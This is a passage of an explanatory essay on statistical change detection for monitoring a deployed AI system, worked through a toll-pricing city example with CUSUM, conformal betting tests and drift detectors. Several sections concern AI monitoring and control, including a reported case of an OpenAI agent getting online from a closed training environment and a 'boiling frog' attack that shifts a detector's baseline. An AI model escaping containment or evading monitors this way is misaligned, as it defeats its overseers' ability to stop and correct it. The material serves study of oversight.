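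The city knows even less about the second distribution, because nobody can say in advance how drivers will change. A CUSUM tuned to a drop from 3% to 1% would take more than 2,000 years on average to raise an alarm if the response instead rose to 5%, which would also invalidate the proof. The city could run a second CUSUM to detect stronger responses, but to keep the overall rate at one false alarm per 1,000 days, each detector would need a γ of about 2,000. The delay for the drop to 1% would then rise from 43 days to 51. Lorden found a version of CUSUM that also searches over the size of the shift and still achieves a delay of log γ / D for each size, but again only in the limit of large γ.

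All these calculations fix the rate of false alarms first, and the delay follows from it. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) instead fixes the delay and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. That seems more natural for a safety monitor, provided the city knows how long it can wait. If the city needs to detect the drop from 3% to 1% within two weeks on average, it must accept a false alarm about every 54 days, even if days are independent and the distributions are known.

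## How much harm builds up before an alarm

CUSUM takes 43 days on average to detect the drop from 3% to 1%, but the hospital road can stay jammed for longer than that. The city has to collect and check its traffic counts before CUSUM can use them. After an alarm, officials have to decide whether to believe it, then switch the system off and wait for the traffic to recover.

Suppose the counts arrive 14 days late, officials spend 7 days ruling out a broken sensor, switching back to the old price list takes only a minute, and drivers need 10 days to return to their usual routes. The average response time, from when drivers change their behavior to when the effects end, is then 14 + 43 + 7 + 10 = 74 days.

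### A fast stop doesn't help if the alarm is late

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the company's research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. This is valuable when the danger comes from the model's own actions, which a monitor can check as they happen. It would do little for the toll city, because officials there wouldn't know for weeks that they had a reason to stop.

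Most of the delay can also come after the alarm if the automatic stop fails. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026, an alert fired about 12 minutes after an OpenAI agent got online from a closed training environment. Someone acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours after the alert.

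An operator can limit the time it spends deciding whether to believe an alarm. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would have to pause an activity if staff couldn't dismiss a possible breach as a false positive within 30 minutes. Half an hour is too short for traffic data, but the toll city could apply the same rule with a one-week limit. If officials hadn't found an innocent explanation by then, the city would restore the old price list.

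### How long it takes to recognise a recession

Recessions give some idea of how long people take to recognise a change in a whole society. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when each recession began and ended. For the six recessions since 1980, listed in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee announced the start 4 to 12 months after the economy had peaked, with an average delay of about seven months. The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had started. The committee took even longer to announce the ends of recessions, from 8 to 21 months.

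The committee deliberately waits until it has revised data and no doubt is left, and it hasn't had to change a date since its creation in 1978. Its lags therefore measure how long it takes to be sure of a recession, not how soon anyone could have noticed one. An operator may want to be that sure before switching off a system that people depend on.

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm devised a much faster rule, intended as a trigger for government stimulus. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) found that the rule had signalled all nine US recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. It also gave a false alarm in 1976. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) puts the rule's average delay at 2.1 months, compared with 0.8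 months for a rule that also uses data on job vacancies.

The Sahm rule's signal in 2024 shows why officials hesitate. The indicator rose from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July, according to FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that on the day the July figure came out, Sahm herself said she wasn't concerned that the country was in a recession. The Congressional Research Service noted that output and income were still growing, and that about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force. In June 2026, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still gave February 2020 as the latest peak, so the signal was almost certainly a false alarm. But if the recession had been real, waiting to resolve these doubts would have delayed the stimulus her rule was meant to trigger.

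Average delays also leave out the changes that a detector never finds. In Japan, the Sahm rule identifies only 4 of 11 recessions, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), so a good record in one society is weak evidence that a detector will work in another. Sometimes the data are also missing. For example, FRED has no value of the Sahm rule indicator for October 2025.

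### Harm that stays constant from day to day

Suppose drivers cut their trips by 4%, the upper edge of the response envelope, when the toll rises by 10%. They then start to respond more strongly and clog the road to the other crossing. Suppose also that the daily harm is proportional to how far their response exceeds 4%, with one unit for each standard deviation, or 5 percentage points. The table multiplies this daily harm by CUSUM's average delay when it is set to give one false alarm per 1,000 days. The last column adds the city's other 31 days of response time. These totals are an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

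| Shift in standard deviations | Average cut after a 10% toll rise | CUSUM's delay in days | Harm before the alarm | Harm with 31 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 4% to 9% | 10.5 | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| 0.5 | from 4% to 6.5% | 31 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 0.1 | from 4% to 4.5% | 243 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| 0.05 | from 4% to 4.25% | 431 | 21.6 | 23.1 |

A modest shift, of about 0.1, does the most harm before the alarm. When the shift falls from 1 to 0.1, the harm per day falls to a tenth but the delay grows 23 times, so the total harm more than doubles. For smaller shifts, the delay can't keep growing as fast, because a detector that gives a false alarm every 1,000 days will go off by chance anyway.

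The order reverses over the other 31 days, because a large shift does a lot of harm on each of them. Faster data and decisions therefore help most if the city fears a large shift, while a more sensitive monitor helps most if it fears a small one.

In this calculation, the worst total harm before an alarm grows with the square root of γ, so it rises from 24 units to 77 if the city accepts only one false alarm in 10,000 days. A safety margin lowers the worst total considerably. If drivers start at 3%, in the middle of the envelope, the first percentage point of any shift does no harm, and the worst total is about 9 units, for a shift from 3% to 6%.

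### Harm that compounds

Some harm leads to more harm. A jam may lead bus passengers to drive instead, which makes the next day's jam worse. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) mention losses in financial markets and changes that set off a cascade of events in a power grid.

If harm doubles every ten days, a statistical delay of 31 days multiplies it by about 8.6. A further reporting lag of 14 days multiplies it again by about 2.6, bringing the total increase to about 23 times.

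Even these figures are too low, because they use the average delay, and a late alarm adds far more harm than an equally early one prevents. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be 11 or 51 days. The average is still 31 days, but the harm grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first case and 34 in the second, for an average of 18.

Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, worked out the best detector for this kind of harm. If harm grows by a factor β with each observation, and the first day's harm is 1, a delay of d days leads to a total of

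(β^d − 1)/(β − 1).

He found that ordinary CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best detector when this total is the penalty. The toll city can have this problem with fairly ordinary numbers, such as a shift of half a standard deviation and a γ of 1,000 days. Once a change has gone undetected for a long time, the chance that it is still undetected halves only about every 11 days, while the harm doubles every ten. Each further ten days therefore adds more to the average harm than the ten days before, and in the model the average is infinite. Real jams eventually stop growing, but the average would still depend almost entirely on rare, very late alarms.

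Poor's solution is a small change to CUSUM. As Halme and Koivunen present it, the sum becomes

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1}) + ℓ(x_n) + log β.

The extra term, log β, is about 0.07 a day if harm doubles every ten days. It is added to the sum every day regardless of traffic, so the city has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. In the toll example, this detector takes 36 days on average, five days longer than ordinary CUSUM. But it is the better choice here because very long delays become much less likely and the average growth in harm is finite, at a factor of about 30.

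The city could also accept more false alarms. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proved for a broad class of models that if the penalty for delay rises and the penalty for a false alarm stays the same, the best time to raise the alarm is earlier. A threshold chosen for steady harm is therefore too high if the harm compounds.

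### Harm that can't be undone

Suppose the hospital closes its emergency department for good after 30 days of jams. An alarm on day 31 is as useless as one on day 300, so the average delay is of little use to the city. It needs to know the chance of an alarm before the closure.

For threats such as physical or computer attacks, where a detection after the deadline counts as a miss, Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, recommend maximising the probability of detection within a fixed window. They also object to measuring false alarms by γ, because a long average does not guarantee a low chance of a false alarm in any particular week. The alarm clock that rings every 1,000 days, for example, is certain to give a false alarm in the last week of each cycle. They instead limit the chance of a false alarm in any window of m days, given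 that none has occurred so far. If that chance is at most α, γ is at least 1 + m(1 − α)/α. A limit of 1% for any ten days therefore guarantees a γ of at least 991 days.

For the drop from 3% to 1%, CUSUM with a γ of 1,000 days raises an alarm within 30 days only about 36% of the time. If the city accepts a false alarm every 100 days, the chance rises to 84%, and with this deadline the extra false alarms may well be worth it. But if the counts arrive 14 days late and officials take 7 days to believe the alarm, CUSUM has only nine days of data. The chance of stopping the system in time then falls to about 20% with a false alarm every 100 days, and to less than 1% with one every 1,000 days. No threshold will protect the emergency department without an unreasonable number of false alarms. The city would need faster data or a system that can't cause such long jams.

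### From response time to a harm budget

The city can also work backwards from a harm budget, the most harm it will allow to build up between a change in drivers' responses and the system's effective withdrawal. If it knows its response time, it can then calculate a limit on how much harm the system should be able to do per day.

Suppose the budget is 740 minutes of ambulance delays. With a response time of 74 days and steady harm, the system may cause at most 10 minutes of delay a day. But 74 days is only an average. For the drop from 3% to 1%, CUSUM takes more than 93 days to raise an alarm in one case out of twenty. To stay within the budget in the other nineteen, the city has to plan for a response time of 124 days, which lowers the limit to 6 minutes a day. If the harm doubles every ten days, the system may cause only about 19 seconds of delay on the first day, even with the average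 response time of 74 days.

Allowing only half as large a change in tolls would halve the daily harm but barely reduce the total, because drivers' responses would be harder to measure. A 5% toll rise would cut trips by 1.5% before the drop and 0.5% after it, while the weather would cause as much random variation as before. CUSUM's average delay would grow from 43 days to 111, and the whole response time from 74 days to 142. With half the harm per day, the total would be equivalent to 71 days at the full rate, compared with 74 before. A city with several toll bridges would probably do better to let the system run only one of them, with full-size toll changes. The harm would fall, and the data from that bridge would be about as informative as before.

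A faster AI system uses up the harm budget sooner. CUSUM's delay is a number of observations, and Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations take one second at 60 samples a second but two months at one a day. Engineers can speed up a machine's sensors, but they can't make commuters travel to work more than once a day. Counting cars every minute mostly measures the same day's conditions, such as its weather, repeatedly.

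Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI system that approves ten times as many loans a day, and borrowers begin to default more often than the system's safety proof allows. Because borrowers still take months to miss their payments, the bank will have made about ten times as many bad loans by the time it notices as it would have with loan officers. To keep to the same harm budget, it would have to cut the possible loss on each loan to a tenth or slow the system down.

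Making decisions faster does less harm where people respond quickly and independently of one another. An online shop that serves ten times as many customers a day also gets ten times as many responses, often within minutes, so it may detect a change much sooner.

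## Tests that do not need to know how people will change

CUSUM needs a description of how drivers will behave after a change, which the city doesn't have. Some newer tests need only a record of past days, and they look for a change by betting that one has happened.

### Betting that something has changed

These tests start from exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations carries no information. If it holds, a shuffled list of the city's daily measurements is as probable as the real one. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains how to test exchangeability as the data arrive.

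The city first gives each day a strangeness score, such as the forecast cut in trips minus the measured cut. Here, a high score means drivers responded less than expected. The city then ranks today's score among all the scores so far. The conformal p-value is the share of days with a higher score than today's, with ties broken at random. If today is the strangest of 100 days, its p-value is between 0 and 0.01. When the days are exchangeable, today is equally likely to take any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent of each other. None of this depends on the shape of the measurements' distribution.

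A bettor now starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

With ε = −1, the bettor gains when p is below 0.5 and loses when it is above. If nothing has changed, p is uniform and the multiplier averages 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The running wealth is therefore a test martingale, and statisticians call it a conformal test martingale because the bets are on conformal p-values.

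If every p-value is 0.25, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 each day, reaching 87 after 20 days and passing 100 on day 21. If the city raises an alarm when the wealth reaches c, then by Ville's inequality the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c, however long the city watches and however often it looks. To see why, suppose many bettors each stop playing when they reach 100. Their bets are fair, so their average wealth stays at 1. If more than 1% of them had reached 100, those bettors alone would push the average above 1.

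Real drivers would give weaker evidence. If their response drops from 3% to 1%, the average p-value falls only to 0.39. With a long record of normal days to compare against, the wealth from this bet grows about 7% a day and takes about 70 days to pass 100. The city also doesn't know in which direction drivers will change. Vovk and colleagues split the wealth equally among ε = −1, ε = 1 and no bet, and each day they redistribute 1% of it evenly among the three. In the toll example, the initial split alone adds about 16 days to the detection time.

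The choice of score strongly affects how quickly the test detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then gave them red ones. With the errors of a random forest (a standard prediction method) as the score, the median delay was 70 wines at a threshold of 100. With absolute errors, it was 222. The fastest score took 29 wines, but it did not use the ratings. It measured how far each wine's properties were from those of the nearest training wine. A similar score in the toll city would quickly detect new kinds of traffic, but these do not necessarily mean that people are responding differently to tolls.

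### Why older systems are harder to monitor

While nothing changes, bettors' average wealth stays at 1 only because a few lucky bettors win a lot, and the typical bettor loses. With ε fixed at −1, typical wealth shrinks by about 4% a day. If drivers change after 1,000 normal days, the bettor needs about 650 days just to get back to 1. Holding some money back slows the losses but doesn't stop them.

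*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reported that its detection delays in simulations were not significantly worse than those of optimal detectors given the distributions before and after the change. That result does not hold in general, since the standard test's delay can grow in proportion to how long the system ran before the change, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*.

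One remedy is to add a new bettor every day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, developed this idea into a general method. Suppose the city hands out one unit of money each morning and the bettors stake everything they hold. If L_n is the day's multiplier, their total wealth is

M_n = L_n(M_{n−1} + 1).

Fair bets don't create money on average. For the total to reach 1,000, the city must have handed out at least 1,000 units on average, which takes 1,000 days. An alarm at 1,000 therefore guarantees an average run length to false alarm of at least 1,000 days. Old losses no longer matter much, because some bettor has always started recently. An e-detector is any process whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most the expected number of days elapsed, no matter what rule is used to stop it.

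Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found a flaw in how earlier conformal tests applied this idea. Those tests restarted the accounting but kept a single wealth process that carried its whole history, and their delay could grow with the square root of γ. When every bettor starts afresh, the delay for large γ is about log γ / D, which is Lorden's lower bound for any detector.

The city could also keep the lifetime guarantee by giving each new bettor less, so that all the stakes ever handed out add up to 1. If the stakes never rise, the bettor who starts on day 1,000 gets at most a thousandth of a unit. Growing at 7% a day, that bettor's money takes at least 100 days to make up for the smaller stake. Liu, Prinster and Orabona proved in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) that with a lifetime guarantee, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the system's age. For a system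 meant to run for years, controlling the average run length is probably the better choice. If the city licenses the system for fixed periods, it could instead start a new test at each renewal and accept a new 1% risk each time.

### How WATCH ignores some changes

An ordinary conformal test may raise an alarm at a harmless change. To avoid this, WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, runs one test on the inputs alone, such as patients' ages, and another on the model's prediction errors. When the input test passes a threshold, WATCH reweights the reference data to resemble the new inputs. If young patients have become twice as common, past errors on young patients count about double. WATCH raises an alarm if the errors are still unusual after any reweighting. If the input test has not passed its threshold by then, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. If it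 has, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work.

Prinster and colleagues ran WATCH and an ordinary conformal test on a survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so the change was harmless. The conformal test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not.

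They then simulated harmful changes in how outcomes depend on inputs and compared WATCH with an earlier betting method that tracks the model's error rate directly. The table gives average detection delays, measured in observations, over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% lifetime risk | Error tracking, 1% lifetime risk | WATCH, γ = 20,000 | Error tracking, γ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
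| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under a lifetime guarantee. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods controlled the average run length, and on bicycle hire WATCH was no faster. Ordinary conformal tests were about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of reweighting is fewer needless alarms. With one observation a day, even the shortest of these delays would be more than three months.

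The paper's first four versions claimed that the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the error after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The experiments remain valid because the hypothesis that WATCH tests in them satisfies the condition. Drivers' behavior may not satisfy it, since last week's traffic jam probably affects them more than last year's.

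WATCH could also miss an invalidation that matters to the toll city. Suppose leisure drivers become so rare that the total response falls below 2%. If the prediction model is given each driver's type, its predictions stay accurate. WATCH would then adapt to the new mix and raise no alarm, even though the response has left the envelope.

### When changed behaviour starts to look normal

The basic conformal test adds every new day to the pool of days it uses for comparison. After drivers change, the pool fills with changed days and the new behaviour stops looking unusual. Vovk and colleagues saw this in some of their wine experiments, where the wealth stopped growing after several hundred red wines. Suppose the toll city starts with 100 normal days and drivers' response then drops from 3% to 1%. With ε = −1, typical wealth peaks at around 50 after about five months and then shrinks, so whether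 the alarm ever sounds depends largely on luck.

The pool can be fixed at the original 100 days, since a moving window of recent days would absorb a gradual change. But if those 100 days were unusually dry, later days will keep looking strange in the same direction, and a bettor can get rich even though drivers haven't changed. In 2026, Shalev Shaer and colleagues addressed this with conditional conformal martingales, which deduct enough from every bet to cover the likely error in the pool. Liu and colleagues kept the deduction, added new bettors over time, and removed most of the settings users had to choose. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their version detected shifts two to five times as fast as earlier conformal tests.

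Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, manage without the tax. A fixed pool of n scores divides the scale into n + 1 gaps. They proved that, if nothing has changed, the t-th new score falls into gap j with probability

(1 + N_j)/(n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. A gap that has already caught many scores is likely to catch more, perhaps because it is wide. Betting against these odds is fair even though the pool never changes. In a test with corrupted images and a pool of only 20 clean ones, their method reached an 80% detection rate after 28 images. The standard conformal test took 176, and the taxed version had not got there after 5,000.

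A fixed pool of reference days also limits what any such test can detect. Kuang and Xia proved a ceiling on the chance of detection for every test that makes no assumptions about the distributions, however long it runs. With a 1% lifetime risk of a false alarm, the ceiling for the drop from 3% to 1% is about 95% with 100 reference days and 37% with 25. For a drop from 2.1% to 1.6%, the ceiling is 9% even with 100 days. Watching for longer after launch adds no data on how drivers behaved before it, so the city would need a longer pre-launch survey.

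### Wet weeks and overlapping forecasts

Ville's inequality limits the city's risk of a false alarm only if the days are exchangeable. A wet week produces a run of similar p-values, so the bet can grow even though drivers haven't changed. If half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day, the chance that the bet with ε = −1 ever reaches 100 rises from at most 1% to roughly 20%.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a severe case of overlapping outcomes. Its models forecast the next 96 time steps, so two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. The simulations contained no change, and the threshold was set for a 5% risk of a false alarm. When every forecast had fresh outcomes, the wealth crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, which is within the 5% limit, but it crossed in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th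 forecast restored the guarantee, provided the scores came from the true model.

They found the same problem in real data on electricity, traffic and weather. The errors of three forecasting models crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, even though nobody was updating the models. The real data may have changed, but the errors were clearly dependent on each other. In the electricity data, the scores still showed a weekly cycle.

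Traffic is not strictly exchangeable, because a Sunday in July differs from a Monday in November. The city could compare Mondays only with Mondays, but it would then get just 52 observations a year for each day of the week. To compare within the same season as well, it would need several years of data from before launch.

Social networks make testing harder because they link people's choices. If a navigation app sends 20,000 drivers down the same back street, that is one event, and treating it as 20,000 independent choices would produce overwhelming false evidence that the model has failed. Counting the whole day as one observation is safer, but it makes the test slow.

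Another option is to model the dependence. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives an e-detector for a system that switches with fixed probabilities between two states, which could be a jammed road and a clear one. The city could then look for a change in how often one jammed day follows another, without knowing the probabilities before or after. But it would have to assume that tomorrow's traffic depends only on today's, which is itself a claim about how traffic behaves.

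### Testing the verified model's own forecasts

The city's model is supposed to account for the season, the weather and the toll, so it makes more sense to test whether its forecasts are right than whether one day resembles another. If the model gives a probability distribution for each day, the city can record what share of that distribution lies below the actual outcome. If the one-day-ahead forecasts are correct, these shares are uniform and independent, even when traffic is highly seasonal. The city can therefore bet on them as it would on conformal p-values. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) developed tests of this kind.

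In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied these tests to inflation, which depends on the decisions of millions of people. They built several forecasting models and tested them month by month, on 470 forecasts for the United States and 175 for the euro area. Simple models were mostly well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often things happened. A more elaborate family of models was overconfident, and failed most clearly during the global financial crisis in the United States and after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the whole sample often missed such episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another.

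Overlap is a problem here too, since successive 12-month forecasts share 11 months. Grob and colleagues split these forecasts into 12 series, each with its own bettor, and raise the threshold. With 12 series, the average of the bettors' highest wealth so far must reach about 675 instead of 100.

The city should run this test on the original verified model, even if it retrains another model to set the tolls. Han and colleagues introduced lasting changes into their data and ran an e-detector on the errors of a frozen model and of a model that kept adapting. Within 960 time steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with the frozen model and in none with the adaptive model, which had adjusted to the change before the detector could find it.

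A verified model with a response envelope may not give a single probability distribution, because the proof allows any average cut between 2% and 4%. The city can bet directly against this range. If x is the day's measured cut in per cent, one bettor's wealth could change by the factor

1 + 0.04 × (2 − x).

This bet is fair or unfavourable as long as drivers' expected cut, given everything that has happened so far, is at least 2%. The cut must also never exceed 27%, or the bettor's wealth could become negative. A second bettor would test the upper edge. Shin and colleagues use bets on averages like these, which don't require the days to be independent or to come from the same distribution. They looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' average points margin, using a detector designed to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. It found an improvement in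 the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

This seems the most relevant test for the toll city because it ignores changes inside the envelope, but it is slow. After a drop from 3% to 1%, drivers are only one percentage point outside the envelope, so wealth grows by about 2% a day and takes about eight months to reach 100.

### A quiet test does not show that the model is right

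If the builders got their survey wrong and drivers had always responded by 1%, every new day would resemble the old ones. An exchangeability test would therefore never raise an alarm. The bet against the envelope could reveal the mistake, because it compares drivers' behavior with the proof's assumption rather than with their past behavior.

A bet can also miss a real change. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, points out that the simple bet 1 + ε(p − 0.5) responds to a change in the average p-value but may miss a change in spread or skewness. Kuang and Xia tried data whose spread had grown by half while the average stayed the same. After 1,000 observations, simple tests like this had almost never detected the change, while one designed to detect changes in spread almost always had. Running several bets side by side helps, but someone still has to choose bets that can detect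 the change that occurs.

Calibrated forecasts can also be wrong. Suppose the model overestimates drivers' response on weekdays and underestimates it at weekends, but its stated probabilities are right overall. A test that pools all the days may show little error, even though the weekday response is outside the envelope. The city would have to test weekdays separately to detect this.

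## Slow drift that builds up without an abrupt change

The delays calculated so far assume that drivers switch overnight from one stable response to another. People more often change a few at a time, as one driver hears about the back streets from a neighbour and another stops taking the bus. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, distinguish abrupt drift from this gradual kind. Change can also recur. If commuters go away every August, the response to tolls may shift that month and shift back in September.

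Recurring change is fairly easy to handle if the builders survey drivers for a whole year, because they can then make the response envelope depend on the season. A detector that compares each day with the previous two months may raise an alarm in August and another in September, even though drivers are doing what they do every year.

Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose drivers' response to a 10% toll rise grows by 0.05 percentage points a day. The average cut in trips goes from 3% to 4%, the upper edge of the envelope, in 20 days, and reaches 8% after 100 days. But each day's change is only 0.01 standard deviations of the daily measurements. A lasting shift of that size would supply only 0.00005 units of evidence a day, against 0.08 for the drop from 3% to 1%. The city can detect the drift only by adding up evidence over many days and comparing the measurements with the right baseline.

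### When the reference moves too

Suppose the city's detector compares each day with the average of the previous 60 days. Those days are about 30 days old on average, so today's response is about 0.3 standard deviations above their average. The gap will still be about 0.3 tomorrow, because the average rises as fast as the response does.

| Days since the drift began | Average cut after a 10% toll rise | Gap from the previous 60 days, in standard deviations | Gap from the certified baseline, in standard deviations |
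|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 6% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.3 | 2.0 |

If the city decides to ignore gaps below 0.5, this detector will raise an alarm only by chance. A more sensitive one might find a steady gap of 0.3, but a drift ten times slower produces a gap of only 0.03, or 0.15 percentage points, for as long as the drift lasts.

A longer memory helps, though not always by much. Ross and colleagues' detector estimates the normal level from all the data so far. If the drift starts on launch day, that average moves half as far as the drivers do, so the gap after 100 days is 0.5 instead of 1.0. Adding new days makes the baseline more precise while nothing changes, but *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) warns that it can also absorb a weak change.

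Attackers can exploit this. In 2009, Benjamin Rubinstein and colleagues studied detectors that learn what normal traffic on a computer network looks like and regularly retrain on recent data. An attacker who adds a little junk traffic, and a little more before each retraining, can shift what the detector treats as normal until it misses a real attack. Rubinstein's team called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the (false) story that a frog won't jump out of water that heats slowly enough. In the toll city, a delivery firm that wanted smaller toll rises could gradually exaggerate its response to them.

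Routine retraining creates the same problem without an attacker. If the city refits its forecasts every day to the previous 60 days, the forecasts lag behind drivers' true response by about 1.5 percentage points. The noise is so large that this lag raises the typical forecast error only from about 5.0 to 5.3 percentage points. After 100 days, the forecasts are still nearly as accurate as at launch, but drivers' response is twice the highest value the proof allows.

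Ross and colleagues excluded drift that doesn't raise the error rate, because a classifier that still works needs no repair. That is reasonable for a spam filter, but not for a system with a safety proof. The city can retrain its forecasting models at any time, but it should change the certified baseline only when it has a new survey and a new proof.

### How far is too far

Society is always changing, so a detector that compares today's drivers with a fixed baseline from the launch year will eventually raise an alarm, whether or not the change matters. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* that a test for exactly zero change "will reject eventually". They recorded the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes about every five minutes for 50 hours, and used a stretch of the night as the baseline. All four standard detectors they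 tried raised an alarm before any reading left the normal range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre.

Statisticians deal with this by stating a tolerance, Δ, and testing whether the average has moved further than that. For averages that change smoothly, Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, test the hypothesis

|μ(t) − μ₀| ≤ Δ at every time t,

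where μ(t) is the average at time t and μ₀ is the baseline. They estimate μ(t) by fitting a short straight line to the observations around each date. The test rejects the hypothesis if the largest distance from the baseline exceeds Δ by more than noise would explain.

Their test is for records that are already complete. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) developed a version that runs as the data arrive. It also assumes smooth change, whereas Bastian and colleagues' method allows any number of sudden jumps. On the glucose data, their method raised no alarm with a tolerance of 4 millimoles per litre.

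Bastian and colleagues say that knowledge of the subject should usually determine Δ. For a verified system, Δ should come from the proof. With μ₀ at 3% and Δ at one percentage point, the hypothesis is that the response lies in the envelope, between 2% and 4%. The drivers' response could drift within that range for ten years without giving the city a reason to act. If it settled at 4.5%, an alarm would be correct, however slow the change had been. If the city widened Δ because it was tired of alarms, it would get fewer of them, but the proof would still not cover its actual drivers.

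The city should therefore also measure from the middle of the envelope. If the survey before launch found an average cut of 2.5%, the lower edge would be half a point away and the upper edge one and a half points away, so a single tolerance around that average would be wrong on at least one side. Heinrichs's method allows a fixed target in place of a measured baseline, so the city can use the middle of the envelope as the target.

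Detection takes longer this way, because the city has to show that drivers are outside the envelope, not just that they have changed. Suppose the city watches a 30-day average, which noise typically moves by about 0.9 percentage points, and raises an alarm when the average is three times that amount beyond the envelope's edge, at about 6.7%. With the drift in the table, the average reaches that level around day 90, when drivers have been outside the envelope for 70 days.

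Bastian and colleagues' method can give some earlier warning because it can show, at any time, the largest tolerance that the data already rule out. The city might learn in the spring that drivers are at least 0.4 points from the centre of the envelope, and in the summer that they are at least 0.7 points from it. It could then begin a new survey before drivers reach the edge.

### Detectors for changes that grow

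Ordinary CUSUM is designed for a response that jumps to a new level and stays there. A detector designed for a change that grows can make better use of the data. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the theory of the shortest possible delay to changes that grow over time. Let g(n) be the average total evidence from the first n days after a change starts. For large γ, the shortest worst-case average delay is about the number of days g(n) takes to reach log γ.

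For an abrupt change, g(n) is nD and the delay is log γ / D, as before. If the response drifts by c standard deviations a day, the daily evidence grows with the square of the time since the drift began, and g(n) is about c²n³/6. The delay is therefore about

(6 log γ / c²)^(1/3).

With γ at 1,000 days and c at 0.01, this comes to 75 days. If the drift is ten times slower, it comes to 346 days. Both figures are rough, since the formula is accurate only for very large γ.

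Slower drift takes longer to detect, but it also does less harm per day. In the units used earlier, the faster drift does about 15 units of harm before the alarm and the slower one about 11. By the same kind of formula, an overnight jump from 3% to 8% also does about 11. So drift isn't especially harmful if the city uses a fixed baseline and a detector designed for that kind of drift.

CUSUM can keep a single running sum, but a detector for growing changes has to do a separate calculation for every day on which the drift might have started. Liang and colleagues limit the computation by considering only a window of recent starting days. The window has to be longer than the expected detection delay, so the city would need to search back nearly a year to find the slower drift. If the city doesn't know how fast the response will grow, the detector must also search over possible rates and use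 a higher threshold to compensate. Liang and colleagues used this version to look for new waves of COVID-19 in US counties, where daily cases grow roughly exponentially at first.

Their theory also covers changes that fade. Suppose the response drops from 3% to 1% after a newspaper tells drivers to ignore the tolls, and then recovers so that the evidence on day n is 0.08/n. The total evidence would then take about 10^37 days to reach log 1,000. Missing this change hardly matters, because the response is back at 2% on the fourth day. If drivers had started near the edge of the envelope, they could stay outside it for much longer, and the city would probably never detect it.

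### What standard detectors did with gradual change

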